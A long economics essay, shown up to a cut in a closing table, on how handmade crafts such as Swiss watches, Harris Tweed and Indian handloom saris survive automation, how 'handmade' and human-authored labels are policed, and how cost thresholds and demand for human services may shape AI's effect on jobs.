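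The English designer William Morris set up a decorating firm in 1861. He wanted ordinary people to own beautiful things, made by workers who enjoyed making them. His workshops dyed cloth, wove tapestries and knotted carpets by hand, but most of their customers were rich. The architect W. R. Lethaby recorded that Morris, while working on an industrialist's house, complained of "ministering to the swinish luxury of the rich".

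The trouble is arithmetic. Leaving out materials, the cost of a handmade thing in the buyer's own working time is

hours the buyer must work = hours of labor in the good × (maker's hourly pay / buyer's hourly pay)

If a rug takes 200 hours to knot, a buyer who earns the same wage as the knotter must work 200 hours, or about five weeks, to pay for the knotting. A buyer who earns ten times as much as the knotter needs only 20 hours, whether because the buyer is rich or because the knotter is poorly paid. William Morris would not pay his workers so little, so his customers were mostly wealthy. The Chaucer that his private press printed in 1896 cost £20, more than ten weeks' pay for a skilled London printer.

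The remaining way to lower the price is to put fewer hours of handwork into the good. Morris did some of this too, selling machine-woven carpets alongside the hand-knotted ones. Each craft industry below has faced the same problem, that more handwork means a higher price, with different results for its workers.

### Swiss watches after quartz

A mechanical watch runs on a coiled spring, and a quartz watch on a battery and a vibrating crystal. The Japanese company Seiko began selling quartz wristwatches in 1969, and within a decade they were cheaper than Swiss mechanical watches. They were also far more accurate, drifting by a few seconds a month, while even a fine mechanical watch drifts by seconds a day. Employment in the Swiss watch industry fell from 89,000 in 1970 to 33,000 in 1985, according to Works in Progress' *Watch men* (2025). In 1983 the historian David Landes thought the master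 craftsmen's time had probably passed.

More than half of the lost jobs have since come back. *Swiss Watch Industry Employers’ Association*, a notice from the trade federation FH, puts employment in September 2024 at just over 65,000. FH's *Swiss watch exports in 2025* reports that employment fell 1.3 percent over the next year.

Swiss firms did this by charging much more for fewer watches. *Swiss Watch Industry 2026* (Faurote, 2026) reports that they exported 43 percent fewer watches in 2025 than in 2016 but earned 34 percent more from exports. The table's 2018 figures come from FH's *Swiss watch exports* (2025), and its 2025 figures come from HoroStat's *Swiss Watch Export Statistics* (2026), which credits them to FH.

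| Swiss wristwatch exports | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical, number | 7.5 million | 5.2 million |
| Mechanical, average export price | CHF 2,170 | CHF 4,010 |
| Quartz, number | 16.2 million | 9.4 million |
| Quartz, average export price | CHF 220 | CHF 370 |
| Total value | CHF 19.9 billion | CHF 24.4 billion |

Mechanical watches made up 36 percent of Swiss watch exports by number in 2025 and 86 percent by value. In the first half of 2026, the number of exported mechanical watches with an export price under CHF 500 rose 23.8 percent, according to FH's *Swiss watch exports in the first half of 2026*. By October, the year's watch exports were worth 3.4 percent more than at the same point the year before, according to La Télé's *Les exportations horlogères suisses progressent de 9,1 % en octobre* (2026).

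The average Swiss mechanical watch sells for almost 11 times as much as the average Swiss quartz watch, but the price difference reflects much more than how the watches are made. Many of the expensive ones contain gold, and buyers also pay for the brand. Cartier's cheapest steel quartz Tank retails for CHF 3,150, although a basic quartz movement (the working part of the watch) wholesales for about a dollar.

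A mechanical watch is not necessarily handmade. When the consultant Nicolas Hayek merged the two biggest Swiss watch groups in 1983, he moved production into a few automated plants. Even prestigious brands such as Omega had to stop making their own movements and use shared ones. By Morgan Stanley's estimate, cited in Revolution's *What we can learn from Morgan Stanley’s Ninth Annual Swiss Watch Report*, Rolex sold about 1.15 million watches in 2025, which is more than any firm makes entirely by hand.

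The best evidence that some buyers wanted handwork comes from Blancpain, a nearly defunct watch brand that Jean-Claude Biver and Jacques Piguet bought for 22,000 francs in 1981. Biver promoted its watches as handmade and promised never to sell a quartz one. Sales reached almost 9 million francs in 1985 and 56 million in 1991. But Blancpain was small, and its buyers were also getting a rare object with a long history, so even in this case it is hard to tell how much they were paying for the handwork.

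In *Mechanisms of Technology Re-Emergence and Identity Change in a Mature Field* (2013), Ryan Raffaelli of Harvard Business School studied how the rest of the industry adopted the same idea. He collected 700 Swiss watch advertisements from trade journals between 1970 and 2008 and recorded what each one emphasized. Before 1983, when the Swiss still sold watches as precise instruments, about 44 percent mentioned a mechanical movement. In 1984, the year after the cheap plastic Swatch appeared, 8 percent did. By 2006 the share was 78 percent, and no advertisement in the sample mentioned quartz.

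The company's founding date also appeared more often, in 5 percent of advertisements before 1983 and 28 percent after 1990, and references to Switzerland became more common. Raffaelli concludes that watchmakers redefined the old technology as a luxury. The study doesn't establish whether the advertising created the demand or followed it, since both grew over the same years. It does show that the makers stopped competing with quartz on accuracy, where they would have lost.

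The Swiss recovery also depended on quartz. The Swatch had 51 parts instead of the usual 91 and sold for under $50, and Raffaelli credits it with restoring the industry's finances and confidence. Some of the jobs that came back therefore depended on automation.

The buyers are a small group. Morgan Stanley estimates that watches priced above CHF 50,000 made up 1.4 percent of Swiss watch exports by number in 2025, about 200,000 watches, and 37 percent by value. They also accounted for 89 percent of that year's growth. Like Morris's customers, the buyers are wealthy, but they are spread around the world, and Switzerland has most of this market.

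The census covers the whole watch industry, so it doesn't show how many of the 65,000 jobs depend on mechanical watches. Splitting the jobs in proportion to the number of watches would give mechanical ones about 23,000, and splitting them by value would give about 56,000. The first figure is probably too low, since a mechanical watch takes more work to make than other watches. The second may be too high if much of the value is profit, gold and advertising.

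Each watch now takes more labor to make and sell. In 1985 the industry made 60 million watches with 33,000 employees, or around 1,800 per employee. In 2025 it exported about 225 per employee. The 1985 figure may include movements sold without cases, but that would not explain an eightfold difference. Some of the added employees sell, design or promote watches. A jobs forecast should count them, though few people would call what they do craft work.

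### Harris Tweed

Harris Tweed is a woolen cloth from the Outer Hebrides, a chain of islands off northwest Scotland. Under the Harris Tweed Act 1993, sellers may use the name only for cloth that islanders have woven by hand at home from pure new wool. The wool must be dyed and spun on the islands, and the cloth must be finished there.

The rule allows machines to do much of the work. Mills on the islands wash, dye and spin the wool, prepare the yarn for the loom and finish the cloth. The weaver drives the loom by pedaling. Islanders also spun the yarn by hand until 1934, when the trademark's owner changed the definition to allow mill-spun yarn. The change reduced the labor needed for each yard, and output grew to a peak of 7.6 million yards in 1966, when the industry had over a thousand weavers.

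Harris Tweed now has between one and two hundred weavers, who produce around a million meters in a good year. Central heating and the fashion for lighter suits probably reduced demand more than competition from other tweeds did.

Buyers mostly get the cloth as jackets, bags and furnishings, which makes the premium easier to afford. Suppose hand-woven tweed costs £50 a meter and similar machine-woven tweed costs £30, roughly in line with shop prices. A jacket needs about two meters, so the hand-woven cloth adds £40. That is 13 percent of the price of a £300 jacket, compared with a 67 percent premium on the cloth alone. Customers who are not rich can therefore afford it without weavers having to work for poverty wages.

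A protected name does not guarantee orders. In 2006 Brian Haggas, a Yorkshire textile businessman, bought the mill that supplied most of the Harris Tweed weavers. He cut its range from about 8,000 patterns to four and kept the cloth for his own line of men's jackets, and many weavers lost most of their work. The industry recovered partly because another mill reopened and sold to a variety of customers. Having several mills to work for may matter as much to weavers as legal protection of the name.

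### Indian handloom weaving

Handloom weaving in India employs over 50 times as many people as the Swiss watch industry, although it lost almost half its jobs in the three decades to 2019–20. The first national handloom census, in 1987–88, counted 6.7 million weavers and allied workers. The number fell to 4.3 million in 2009–10 and to 3.5 million in the fourth and latest census, in 2019–20, when 72 percent of the workers were women.

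Indian weavers earn very little. About two thirds of weaver households earned no more than 5,000 rupees (around $70) a month in the latest census. One person paid the government's advisory floor wage, then 178 rupees a day, would earn that in 28 days, and a household often has more than one person weaving.

Some of the shortfall reflects short hours, so the census income figures don't give an hourly rate. Assam, in the northeast, has more than a million of the workers, and many of them weave between farm jobs and household chores, partly for their own families. Weaving for a family's own use doesn't depend on a price premium or low wages, because it is done in spare time.

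A handwoven sari sold in a shop has to compete with cloth from power looms, and one weaver minding several power looms makes many times as much cloth as a hand weaver. Suppose a plain sari takes three days to weave by hand, and a power loom does the same weaving for 50 rupees. At the floor wage, the hand labor costs 534 rupees, so the buyer pays 484 rupees extra. At twice the floor wage, the buyer would pay 1,018 rupees extra. Low pay cuts the premium by more than half. Low wages also kept hand work competitive in spinning and car washing.

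Buyers at the top of the market do pay a premium for handmade goods. Families buy silk saris from Varanasi and Kanchipuram for weddings, at prices that can equal months of a weaver's income. But a high shop price does not necessarily mean high pay for the weaver, who often works for a merchant. The merchant supplies the silk and the design, pays by the piece, and deals with the customers.

The fall in the number of weavers also suggests that low pay is the main thing keeping the industry going. Workers left in large numbers while other jobs paid more. If buyers' taste were sustaining the industry, rising incomes in India should have raised both demand and weavers' earnings. Most handloom work seems to survive because the people doing it have few better options, while a smaller group of skilled weavers earns a real premium. Counting all 3.5 million jobs as evidence that people will pay for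 human work would be a mistake.

The Handlooms (Reservation of Articles for Production) Act of 1985 also helps hand weavers by letting the government reserve products for them. The list has shrunk from 22 items to 11, including saris, dhotis, towels and shawls. The reservation covers particular fibers and designs, so power looms can lawfully make close substitutes, and inspectors struggle to police hundreds of thousands of small workshops.

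Power-loom owners also sell their cloth as handloom. Machine-woven copies of Varanasi brocades come from the city's own power looms, from Surat in western India and from China. Trained buyers can recognise handloom cloth by traces such as small pinholes along its edges, but few customers know to look for them. The government introduced the Handloom Mark, a label for genuine handloom cloth, in 2006, and producers in Varanasi gained legal protection for the name of their saris in 2009.

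### Why the premium needs proof

Fakes take sales from honest weavers and lower the price they can charge. Suppose a hand-woven sari is worth 3,000 rupees to a buyer, a power-loom copy is worth 1,000, and the buyer cannot tell them apart. If half of the saris sold as handloom are copies, a sensible buyer will offer no more than 2,000. A genuine sari that costs 2,400 to make then sells at a loss, and its maker gives up or switches to a power loom.

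With these figures, honest sellers can cover their costs only while at least 70 percent of the saris are genuine. If the share falls lower, they leave, the proportion of copies rises, and buyers offer still less. The economist George Akerlof described this spiral in 1970, using the used-car market as his example. It can happen even if buyers value handwork as much as ever.

Sellers therefore need a claim that buyers believe, and "handmade" is a weak one because its meaning varies between trades and countries. The US Federal Trade Commission's guides for jewelry are fairly strict. A seller should call a piece handmade only if its maker shaped and finished it from raw materials, such as sheet metal or wire, entirely by hand or with manually controlled tools. A jeweler can still use a power drill, but not a machine that stamps out identical rings.

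US courts have been much looser about liquor labeled handmade. In 2015 a federal judge in Florida dismissed a claim that Maker's Mark had misled customers by calling its bourbon handmade, ruling that no reasonable person would take the word literally. Customers who sued the maker of Tito's Handmade Vodka had somewhat more success in other courts.

The "Swiss made" label depends on where a watch is made and does not require handwork, so a quartz Swatch from an automated line can qualify. Since 2017, at least 60 percent of a watch's manufacturing cost must arise in Switzerland, and the watch must meet further conditions, such as having a Swiss movement.

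| Claim | What a machine may do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harris Tweed | Dyeing, spinning and finishing, but not driving the loom | Inspectors from a statutory authority, who stamp the cloth |
| Swiss made | Anything | The trade federation, customs and the courts |
| Handmade jewelry in the US | Work that the maker's hand controls throughout | The regulator, or a rival who sues |
| "Made by" a seller on Etsy | Cutting and printing from the seller's own design | The seller declares it, and Etsy reviews some listings |
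| Human Authored | Minor help, such as checking spelling and grammar | The author signs a declaration |

### Etsy and the human-made labels

Etsy, an online marketplace for craft goods, loosened its definition of "handmade" as it grew. When it opened in 2005, sellers had to make their handmade goods themselves, which limited how much successful sellers could produce. In 2013 Etsy began allowing them to use outside manufacturers, provided they designed the goods and told Etsy who made them.

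Under rules Etsy published in 2024, sellers can list items they made or designed, vintage items they picked out, and craft materials. They may use a laser cutter or a 3D printer, and they may sell images they generated with AI from their own prompts if they disclose it. A buyer who wants something the seller made by hand therefore has to read the listing closely.

Etsy takes a fee on each sale, so strictly enforcing its rules on handmade goods loses it money immediately, while lax enforcement does its damage later, when shoppers stop believing that goods on the site are special. Potters who throw every bowl themselves lose more from that than Etsy does, because Etsy can still earn fees on factory-made bowls.

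Writers have begun to create labels of their own. The Authors Guild, an association of American writers, launched its Human Authored certification in January 2025. A writer registers a book, signs an agreement that a person wrote the text, and may then print the mark on the cover. The guild allows minor uses of AI, and readers can look up certified books in a public database. Other labels have looser standards, such as the Not By AI badges, which are open to anyone who judges that people created at least 90 percent of the work.

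The Guild can enforce its trademark against a writer who uses the mark dishonestly, but only if it finds out. A Harris Tweed inspector can visit a weaver's shed and look at the loom, whereas a finished novel carries no reliable trace of how its author wrote it. AI-detection software misses some AI text and flags some human writing, and a false accusation could ruin an honest writer. The mark therefore relies mostly on writers' honesty and their fear of being caught.

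### What stops imitation

A trademark and a legal tie to the Outer Hebrides protect Harris Tweed. The orb that inspectors stamp on the cloth has been a registered mark for over a century. In 1964 a Scottish judge ruled against firms that used mainland yarn, holding that the name belonged only to cloth made wholly in the islands. The 1993 Act added a statutory definition. A competitor elsewhere can copy the pattern and even the pedal loom, but can't sell the cloth as Harris Tweed.

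Swiss watchmakers have to police counterfeits far more than tweed makers do, because a fake watch with a famous name is worth much more than fake tweed. In 2025 the Federation of the Swiss Watch Industry (FH) had 1,317,387 online advertisements for counterfeits removed, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The federation also took part in 3,672 seizures covering 221,961 items and trained more than 1,700 customs and police officers.

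The federation says that removing the advertisements prevented over $260 million in sales. That figure is the number of advertisements multiplied by an average price of $200, so it reflects how many advertisements were removed more than how many sales were prevented. It assumes that each advertisement would have sold exactly one watch and that no seller posted a replacement.

Counterfeit watches can fool professionals for a while. Belgian police seized 1,882 expensive watches from a jewelry shop in Antwerp and asked the federation's experts to examine those the brands had not checked. About half of the seized items proved to be counterfeit, assembled from mixed parts, or stolen. Some of the counterfeits were very good and came with forged certificates and guarantees. Because a paper certificate is easier to copy than a watch, certificates also need protection against forgery.

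All this effort protects brand names and the Swiss label but does little for handwork itself, since any factory can legally make a mechanical watch under its own name. A small maker who relies on the word "handmade" has no equivalent protection.

Proving that goods are handmade also has a fixed cost, however much a maker sells. Suppose an inspector costs $40,000 a year. That adds 4 cents a meter to a million meters of tweed, but $40 a bowl for a potter who makes 1,000 bowls, probably more than the premium for handmade work. Potters can divide the cost by sharing a label, as bakeries can share a vision system, but then each depends on the honesty of all the others.

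## How many jobs the cost threshold protects

Harris Tweed weavers depend on customers who care who wove the cloth. Far more people do work that nobody would pay extra to have a person do, and they keep their jobs because a machine would cost their employer more than it saves.

### From exposed work to jobs

Svanberg and colleagues estimated in 2024 that visual tasks take up 1.6 percent of pay in US businesses outside farming, and that firms would save money by automating tasks worth 0.4 percent of pay. Among 1,000 workers on equal pay, visual tasks would amount to 16 jobs' worth of work. Firms would save money by automating about 4 jobs' worth, and people would keep the other 12.

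The table shows how much those numbers change if firms share systems. It applies the percentages that Li and colleagues published in 2026 to the same 16 jobs.

| Jobs' worth of visual work per 1,000 workers | 2024 estimate | 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 16 | 16 |
| Worth automating if each firm has its own system | 4 | 2 |
| Left to people if each firm has its own system | 12 | 14 |
| Left to people if one system serves the whole economy | 2 | Less than 0.1 |

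Cost matters only for exposed work that is technically feasible, meaning that current software can do it well enough. Svanberg and colleagues do not count how many tasks fail this test. Their model assumes that more images always improve accuracy, so a task that software still does badly appears very expensive to automate. Some of the 12 protected jobs are therefore safe only until the software improves.

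Among the 1,000 workers, about 80 have a visual task worth automating, and the machines would free around 5 percent of their time. That adds up to four jobs' worth of work, but not necessarily four dismissals. Visual tasks make up between 2 and 30 percent of the work in any occupation that has them, so a vision system alone could not replace anyone.

### Acemoglu's forecast

The 23 percent figure for visual work became well known because Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won a Nobel prize in 2024, used it to forecast AI's effect on total factor productivity across the whole economy over ten years. Total factor productivity is output relative to the labor and capital used to produce it. In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) write his formula as a product of four numbers and substitute their own values.

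| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% |
| Share of exposed tasks where AI pays within ten years | 23% | 50% |
| Labor cost saved on those tasks | 27% | 40% |
| Labor share in exposed work | 57% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |

Multiplying Acemoglu's first two numbers gives 4.6 percent, which is where his often-quoted claim that AI will profitably take on about 5 percent of tasks comes from. He later lowered his estimate of the productivity gain to about 0.55 percent, because the experiments behind the 27 percent figure had mostly tested easy tasks.

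Aghion and Bunel object that using the 23 percent figure for a forecast assumes AI will get no cheaper for a decade. They take two alternative estimates from simulations by Svanberg and colleagues. If costs fall 22 percent a year, about half of exposed tasks become worth automating within ten years, and if costs halve every year, about 80 percent do. Aghion and Bunel also note that computer vision may be a poor guide to generative AI.

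The objection is right, but more of the disagreement comes from exposure, where Aghion and Bunel use a figure three times Acemoglu's. Changing only the 23 percent to 50 raises his forecast from 0.7 to 1.5 percent, and changing it to 80 raises it to about 2.5 percent. Aghion and Bunel's 60 percent probably overstates the work AI can do, because it comes from a study that rated the abilities jobs require and is not a share of GDP. Their 22 percent is the yearly fall in the price of computing, which is a small part of what a vision system costs.

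Other critics objected to what the forecast leaves out. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) points out that Acemoglu excludes gains from better science because they may take more than ten years to arrive, and calls his paper misleading if many of them come in years 10 to 15. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* also criticizes his choice of channels and finds his analysis of the ones he includes suspect. These are strong points about growth, but they have little bearing on how many existing jobs the threshold protects.

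Multiplying the 19.9 percent by the 23 percent is the weakest step in the estimate for jobs. The 19.9 percent counts tasks that a language model could help a person do much faster. The 23 percent is the share of visual work that firms would hand over entirely to systems they had built themselves. Firms have to build little to use a language model, so the share of its tasks that clear the cost threshold is probably higher than 23 percent.

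A small productivity gain can also come with a large loss of work. The economists Jones and Tonetti point out that a firm switches to a machine when it costs the same as the labor it replaces, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gains come later, as the machine gets cheaper. If a firm replaces $100,000 of labor with a $99,000 machine, it saves 1 percent, but the workers lose all of their pay for the task. For every 1,000 workers, Acemoglu's numbers imply that AI would save 12 jobs' worth of labor if it cut the work in the affected tasks by 27 percent, and 46 if it did all of that work. The productivity forecast alone doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

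Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* that in June 2026 Acemoglu still stood by his estimates of roughly 5 percent of tasks and 0.55 percent. He argued that very large gains from automation would need something close to artificial general intelligence, and that current models fail too often at complex work.

The 5 percent figure now looks low. Esposito and Zhang cite a survey in which 45 percent of employed US adults used generative AI for their jobs by the second quarter of 2026. If those people use it for only a tenth of their work, AI is already used in about 4.5 percent of all work, and most of the ten years remain. The amount of labor it saves is much less certain.

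Productivity statistics can't settle the matter yet. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that US output per hour was 2.4 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. It has grown 2.3 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle, but three of those years came before ChatGPT. The bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gave an earlier estimate that was 0.3 points lower. That revision is more than four times the 0.07 points a year that Acemoglu originally forecast.

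### Whether small niches add up

Rare occupations may be protected because nobody will build a machine to do the work of a few thousand people, but they account for few jobs by definition. The federal occupational survey divides about 155 million US jobs into some 830 detailed occupations. Even if half of these had 10,000 workers each, they would employ about 4 million people, less than 3 percent of the total. The real share must be well below that, since many small occupations, such as astronomers, have only a few thousand workers.

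The cost threshold protects far more jobs in large occupations, such as baking, where workers are spread among employers too small to justify a vision system. If these small employers count as niches, niches account for most of the visual work in the economy.

The historical record seems more reassuring. The economist James Bessen followed the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census to 2010 and found that automation had eliminated only one, elevator operators. Others disappeared because demand fell, as with boardinghouse keepers, or because new technology made the service obsolete, as with telegraph operators.

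Elevator operators were unusually exposed to automation because their job was close to a single task, so a machine that did it left little for the person to do. A manual elevator also needed an operator whenever the building was open, however few people rode it. At 60 hours a week, that meant one and a half full-time jobs per elevator, so automatic controls could pay for themselves even in a building with only one. Large buildings kept their operators for decades after push-button elevators appeared, until control systems could coordinate several cars and passengers were willing to ride without an attendant.

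Most occupations survive because some of their work is harder to automate or some of their employers are smaller, but an occupation can survive after losing most of its jobs. Suppose an occupation has 100,000 workers, of whom 80,000 work at firms large enough to automate. If machines take over 90 percent of the work at those firms, 72,000 jobs disappear. The census would still list the occupation, with 28,000 workers.

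An occupation can lose most of its workers without disappearing. The US had hundreds of thousands of telephone operators in 1950 and now has a few thousand, yet they still have an occupational category. So do typists and travel agents, whom Jones and Tonetti list with elevator operators as once-common workers whose tasks machines now mostly do. Bessen's count is good evidence that automation rarely eliminates an occupation, but it doesn't show how secure the workers' jobs are.

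### Cheaper building and shared services

Coding agents reduce the cost of building a custom system, because most of that cost is engineers' time. In the bakery example, the system pays off at 152 bakers with full engineering costs. If agents cut the build cost by 90 percent, it pays off at 68, and if they also cut the yearly upkeep by 90 percent, it pays off at 16. Agents that only write the software therefore leave much of the protection in place, while agents that can also monitor and repair the system put jobs at small bakeries at greater risk.

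The recent surge in app launches suggests that building software has become easier. Kellogg Insight's *The 4 Stages of AI Adoption* (2026) describes founders who win large companies as customers using coding agents and two or three employees, but it doesn't count them. Esposito and Zhang cite two studies of new firms. One found that firm formation rose by more than 10 percent after ChatGPT's release in industries where AI can help most with starting a business. The other found about 20 percent more startups in industries with greater exposure to AI.

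Although a new app or startup is not the same as a system for checking one bakery's flour, some of these startups will sell to bakeries. A vendor with three employees can survive in a market too small to support one with thirty.

General-purpose AI is already a shared service. JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) tracked payments from the bank accounts of 4.6 million small firms. The median firm paying for AI spent about $80 a month in 2022 and about $30 in 2025, mainly because new users were buying cheap subscriptions. At $30 a month, a subscription costs $360 a year, less than the cost of 17 hours of work at $15 an hour plus benefits. It pays for itself if it saves one person 20 minutes a week, before subtracting the time spent checking its output.

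A threshold that low protects almost nobody, but few people lose their jobs when a business clears it. According to Kellogg Insight, most small businesses are at the simpler levels of use, such as rewriting emails and drafting proposals. Saving twenty minutes a week doesn't free enough time to cut a shift. Jobs at small firms that were once protected by the price of a system may now survive because the time it saves comes in pieces too small to cut.

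### AI use by firm size

The Census Bureau survey found that small firms use office AI less than larger firms do, as would be expected if build cost still mattered. Esposito and Zhang report that the share of all firms using AI had reached 24 percent by October 2026.

JPMorganChase found that the share of small firms that had ever paid for AI rose from 5.2 percent in 2023 to 17.7 percent at the end of 2025. The share was 26.1 percent for firms with employees and 15.3 percent for those without, and the gap remained among firms with similar revenue. This gap fits the cost threshold, because an owner working alone has no wages to save, though JPMorganChase suggests that firms with staff are also better able to put new tools to use. The figures leave out free tools and AI built into other software, and they include firms that paid once and then stopped.

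A business's age may matter as much as its size. It took 77 months for 10 percent of businesses that opened in 2019 to have paid for an AI service, but only about six months for those that opened in 2025. A small shop may never find it worthwhile to change how it works, and still lose its customers to a new shop that started with AI. This kind of replacement usually takes a long time. Esposito and Zhang calculate that in the computing era, firms that entered from 1978 onward took 20 years to reach 42 percent of US payroll jobs.

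### One robot for many small jobs

Physical work has kept more of its protection from automation because each machine has usually done only one task. A café has too little of any one chore to justify a machine for it, so one person does them all. A general-purpose robot could also do all of these chores.

Suppose such a robot costs $15,000 a year in total, and the café pays $20 an hour with benefits. To break even, the robot has to replace 750 hours of work a year, or about 14 a week. Washing dishes might take 6 hours a week, cleaning floors 5 and carrying plates 8. No single task would justify the robot, but the three together would. The combined 19 hours might also be enough to cut a shift, which a machine for one task could not do.

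The robot's maker also spreads the design cost over every café, warehouse and hospital that buys one. But the robot still has to be trained for each new kitchen, and if a technician has to do this, the cost could keep small sites from using one for years.

In October 2025 the robotics company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a humanoid home robot, at $20,000 or $499 a month. If labor costs $15 an hour, the subscription would have to save about 33 hours of work a month to cover its cost. But 1X planned to have its staff guide Neo remotely through chores it had not learned, so some of the work would have shifted to them. The evidence that robots are removing small jobs is much weaker than the evidence for office software, which millions of firms can buy today.

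### What payrolls show

If AI were already replacing many workers, employment should have fallen more in industries that are more exposed to it. Esposito and Zhang tested this with US government data on job gains and losses in 72 industries from the end of 2022 to the first quarter of 2026.

Workplaces that were already open lost jobs equal to 13.6 percent of 2019 employment, after subtracting the jobs they added. This is ordinary turnover, since the pace was no faster than in 2019–2022 and new workplaces more than replaced the losses. Existing workplaces lost another 1.1 points for each standard deviation of extra exposure to language models (a typical step up from the average industry), with a standard error of 1.9. The data are therefore compatible with anything from an extra loss of almost 5 points to a loss 2.5 points smaller. New workplaces did not create noticeably more or fewer jobs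 in exposed industries.

Esposito and Zhang use a model to work out which effects the result rules out. If AI computing suddenly became 50 percent more efficient and existing firms took time to expand, paid hours would fall 4.6 percent at once, and the data contain no such drop. If the same improvement were spread over seven years, hours would fall by at most 0.23 percent, which is too small to detect. They conclude that researchers cannot yet use payroll data to tell slow adoption from no effect.

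The test is even less able to measure how many jobs the threshold protects. If every firm had automated all the visual work worth automating, employment would have fallen by at most 0.4 percent, well within the margin of error. Employment would also have changed little if AI had made workers more productive and firms had kept them to sell more.

One comparison in the paper does show a large difference. In a ranking of industries by how much AI can help someone start a firm, employment growth in the top 20 was 9.5 points lower than in the bottom 20, with a standard error of 2.2. But only 27 of those 40 industries had usable job data, too few for the researchers to adjust for sector. The gap may reflect other differences between the industries since the pandemic.

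Studies of particular groups of workers find larger effects than industry totals do. Esposito and Zhang cite one in which employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell 16 percent relative to other workers. A study of Danish records, by contrast, ruled out effects on pay or hours larger than 2 percent two years after adoption. Both findings could be right, because firms can stop hiring beginners long before they dismiss anyone, and the studies cover different economies and groups of workers.

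A better test of the threshold would compare the same occupation at large and small firms. If the cost of building a system protects visual work, large firms should cut inspectors first, and small firms should follow as systems get cheaper. Firm size should matter much less for work that a subscription service can do.

### How long the protection lasts

Most of the 12 protected jobs per 1,000 belong to the slower second phase of automation that Brookings expects. The cost threshold only delays their automation, and how long depends on how quickly engineering gets cheaper and vendors learn to serve small customers. Language work may skip most of that phase because the shared service already exists. Delays in automating it come mainly from the cost of checking results and reorganizing jobs.

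The cost threshold prevents very little job loss outright, since shared systems could take over most visual work. Jobs made up of many small physical tasks may last longer, but only until one machine can do enough of them to replace a shift.

If 3 percent of an occupation's workers retire each year and nobody replaces them, the occupation shrinks by 46 percent in 20 years without any layoffs. A 50-year-old worker may retire before a machine takes over the work, but a 22-year-old entering the occupation faces a shrinking number of openings, and pay that cannot rise far before the machine becomes worth buying.

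## How many jobs the demand for human work can support

If machines became so cheap and capable that no firm kept a worker for reasons of cost or quality, the only paid work left would be work that buyers want a person to do. Imas expects such work to remain a substantial part of the economy in rich countries, while Trammell expects it to shrink to a very small part.

### Why cheap goods could raise demand for people

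Imas begins by arguing that when machines take over the production of something, it gets cheaper and its buyers have money left over. A household might spend $40,000 a year on things machines can make and $20,000 on childcare, restaurant meals and piano lessons. If the machine-made things fall in price by 80 percent, they cost $8,000, and the household has $32,000 to spare.

If the household spends half of its spare money on more machine-made things and half on human services, its spending on human services rises from $20,000 to $36,000, or from a third of its budget to 60 percent. If it spends all the spare money on machine-made things, human services still get a third. That share falls only if the household gives up some of the human services it already buys.

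Imas expects people to spend much of the spare money on human services, because he thinks these services have a high income elasticity. Income elasticity measures how fast spending on something grows as people get richer. If a service has an elasticity of 1.5, a household that gets 10 percent richer spends about 15 percent more on it. Anything with an elasticity above one takes up a growing share of the budget as income rises. Food has an elasticity below one. About 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900 and under 2 percent do now, because farms became far more productive and people can only eat so much.

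Imas thinks human services should be different because part of their appeal is having what others lack, and people don't tire of that as they tire of food. The experiments on exclusion and art prints support the idea that people value exclusivity. But the argument also depends on richer people spending a larger share of their money on exclusive things, and the experiments don't show that richer bidders do this.

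A piano lesson takes an hour of a teacher's time however cheap pianos become, so lessons get more expensive relative to goods that machines make. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. If people keep buying lessons anyway, the share of spending that goes to teachers rises further.

Imas says the labor share, the fraction of an economy's income paid for work rather than to owners of capital, may well fall. But he claims that spending and jobs will move toward the relational sector, and that this will keep the labor share well above zero.

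### What past growth shows

Imas bases the idea that income drives these shifts on *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2020), which covers agriculture, manufacturing and services in 39 countries since the Second World War. Workers moved between these sectors partly because people got richer and partly because relative prices changed. Rising income accounted for over 73 percent of the movement the paper's model predicts, and Imas puts it at over 75 percent.

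In many earlier models, the effect of income fades as countries grow rich. Comin and colleagues found that it did not fade in their data and was similar for American and Indian households. But the size of the effect depends on the model. Timo Boppart used a different one and concluded that income and prices mattered about equally.

The bigger difficulty is that "services" include banking, telecommunications and software as well as nursing. A family that spends its extra income on streaming subscriptions buys more services but very little human contact.

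*The Race Between Preferences and Technology* (Hubmer, 2023) uses data on all household spending and finds that richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on labor-intensive goods and services. Economic growth should therefore raise labor's share of income. But people who buy labor-intensive services don't always want a person to do the work. Roof repair takes a lot of labor because nobody has built a good roofing robot, and a rich household might happily hire the robot once it exists.

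Imas also points to a 2022 US survey in which the top fifth of households by income spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the bottom fifth, with larger gaps for dining out, entertainment and education. This evidence has the same weakness. Until recently no machine could teach a class or wait on a table, so we can't tell from past spending how much of it reflects a preference for human workers.

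### Trammell's reply

Trammell sets out his full argument in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He accepts that even a mild taste for human work could, in principle, give labor almost all of the economy's income. His reason for doubting it is that inventors keep creating new things for machines to make. Slightly simplified, he writes a person's satisfaction as

satisfaction = *N* × (1 − exp(−*K*/*N*)) + (1 − exp(−*L*))

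Here *K* is the quantity of machine-made goods and *L* the quantity of human-provided ones. The function exp(−*x*) equals 1 when *x* is zero and shrinks toward zero as *x* grows. So *N* is the upper limit on the satisfaction machine-made goods can give, and someone who already has a great many cars and clothes gains almost nothing from more.

Prices in a competitive market are proportional to the satisfaction that one more unit gives, which is exp(−*K*/*N*) for machine-made goods and exp(−*L*) for human-provided ones. Spending on each kind of good is its price times its quantity, so if *K* and *N* are both 10 and *L* is 1, human-provided goods get 9 percent of spending. The table shows what happens when machines make ten times as much, while people's taste for human work and the amount of it stay the same.

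| Ceiling on satisfaction from machine-made goods | Human share of spending |
|---|---|
| Stays at 10 | 99% |
| Doubles to 20 | 35% |
| Triples to 30 | 9% |
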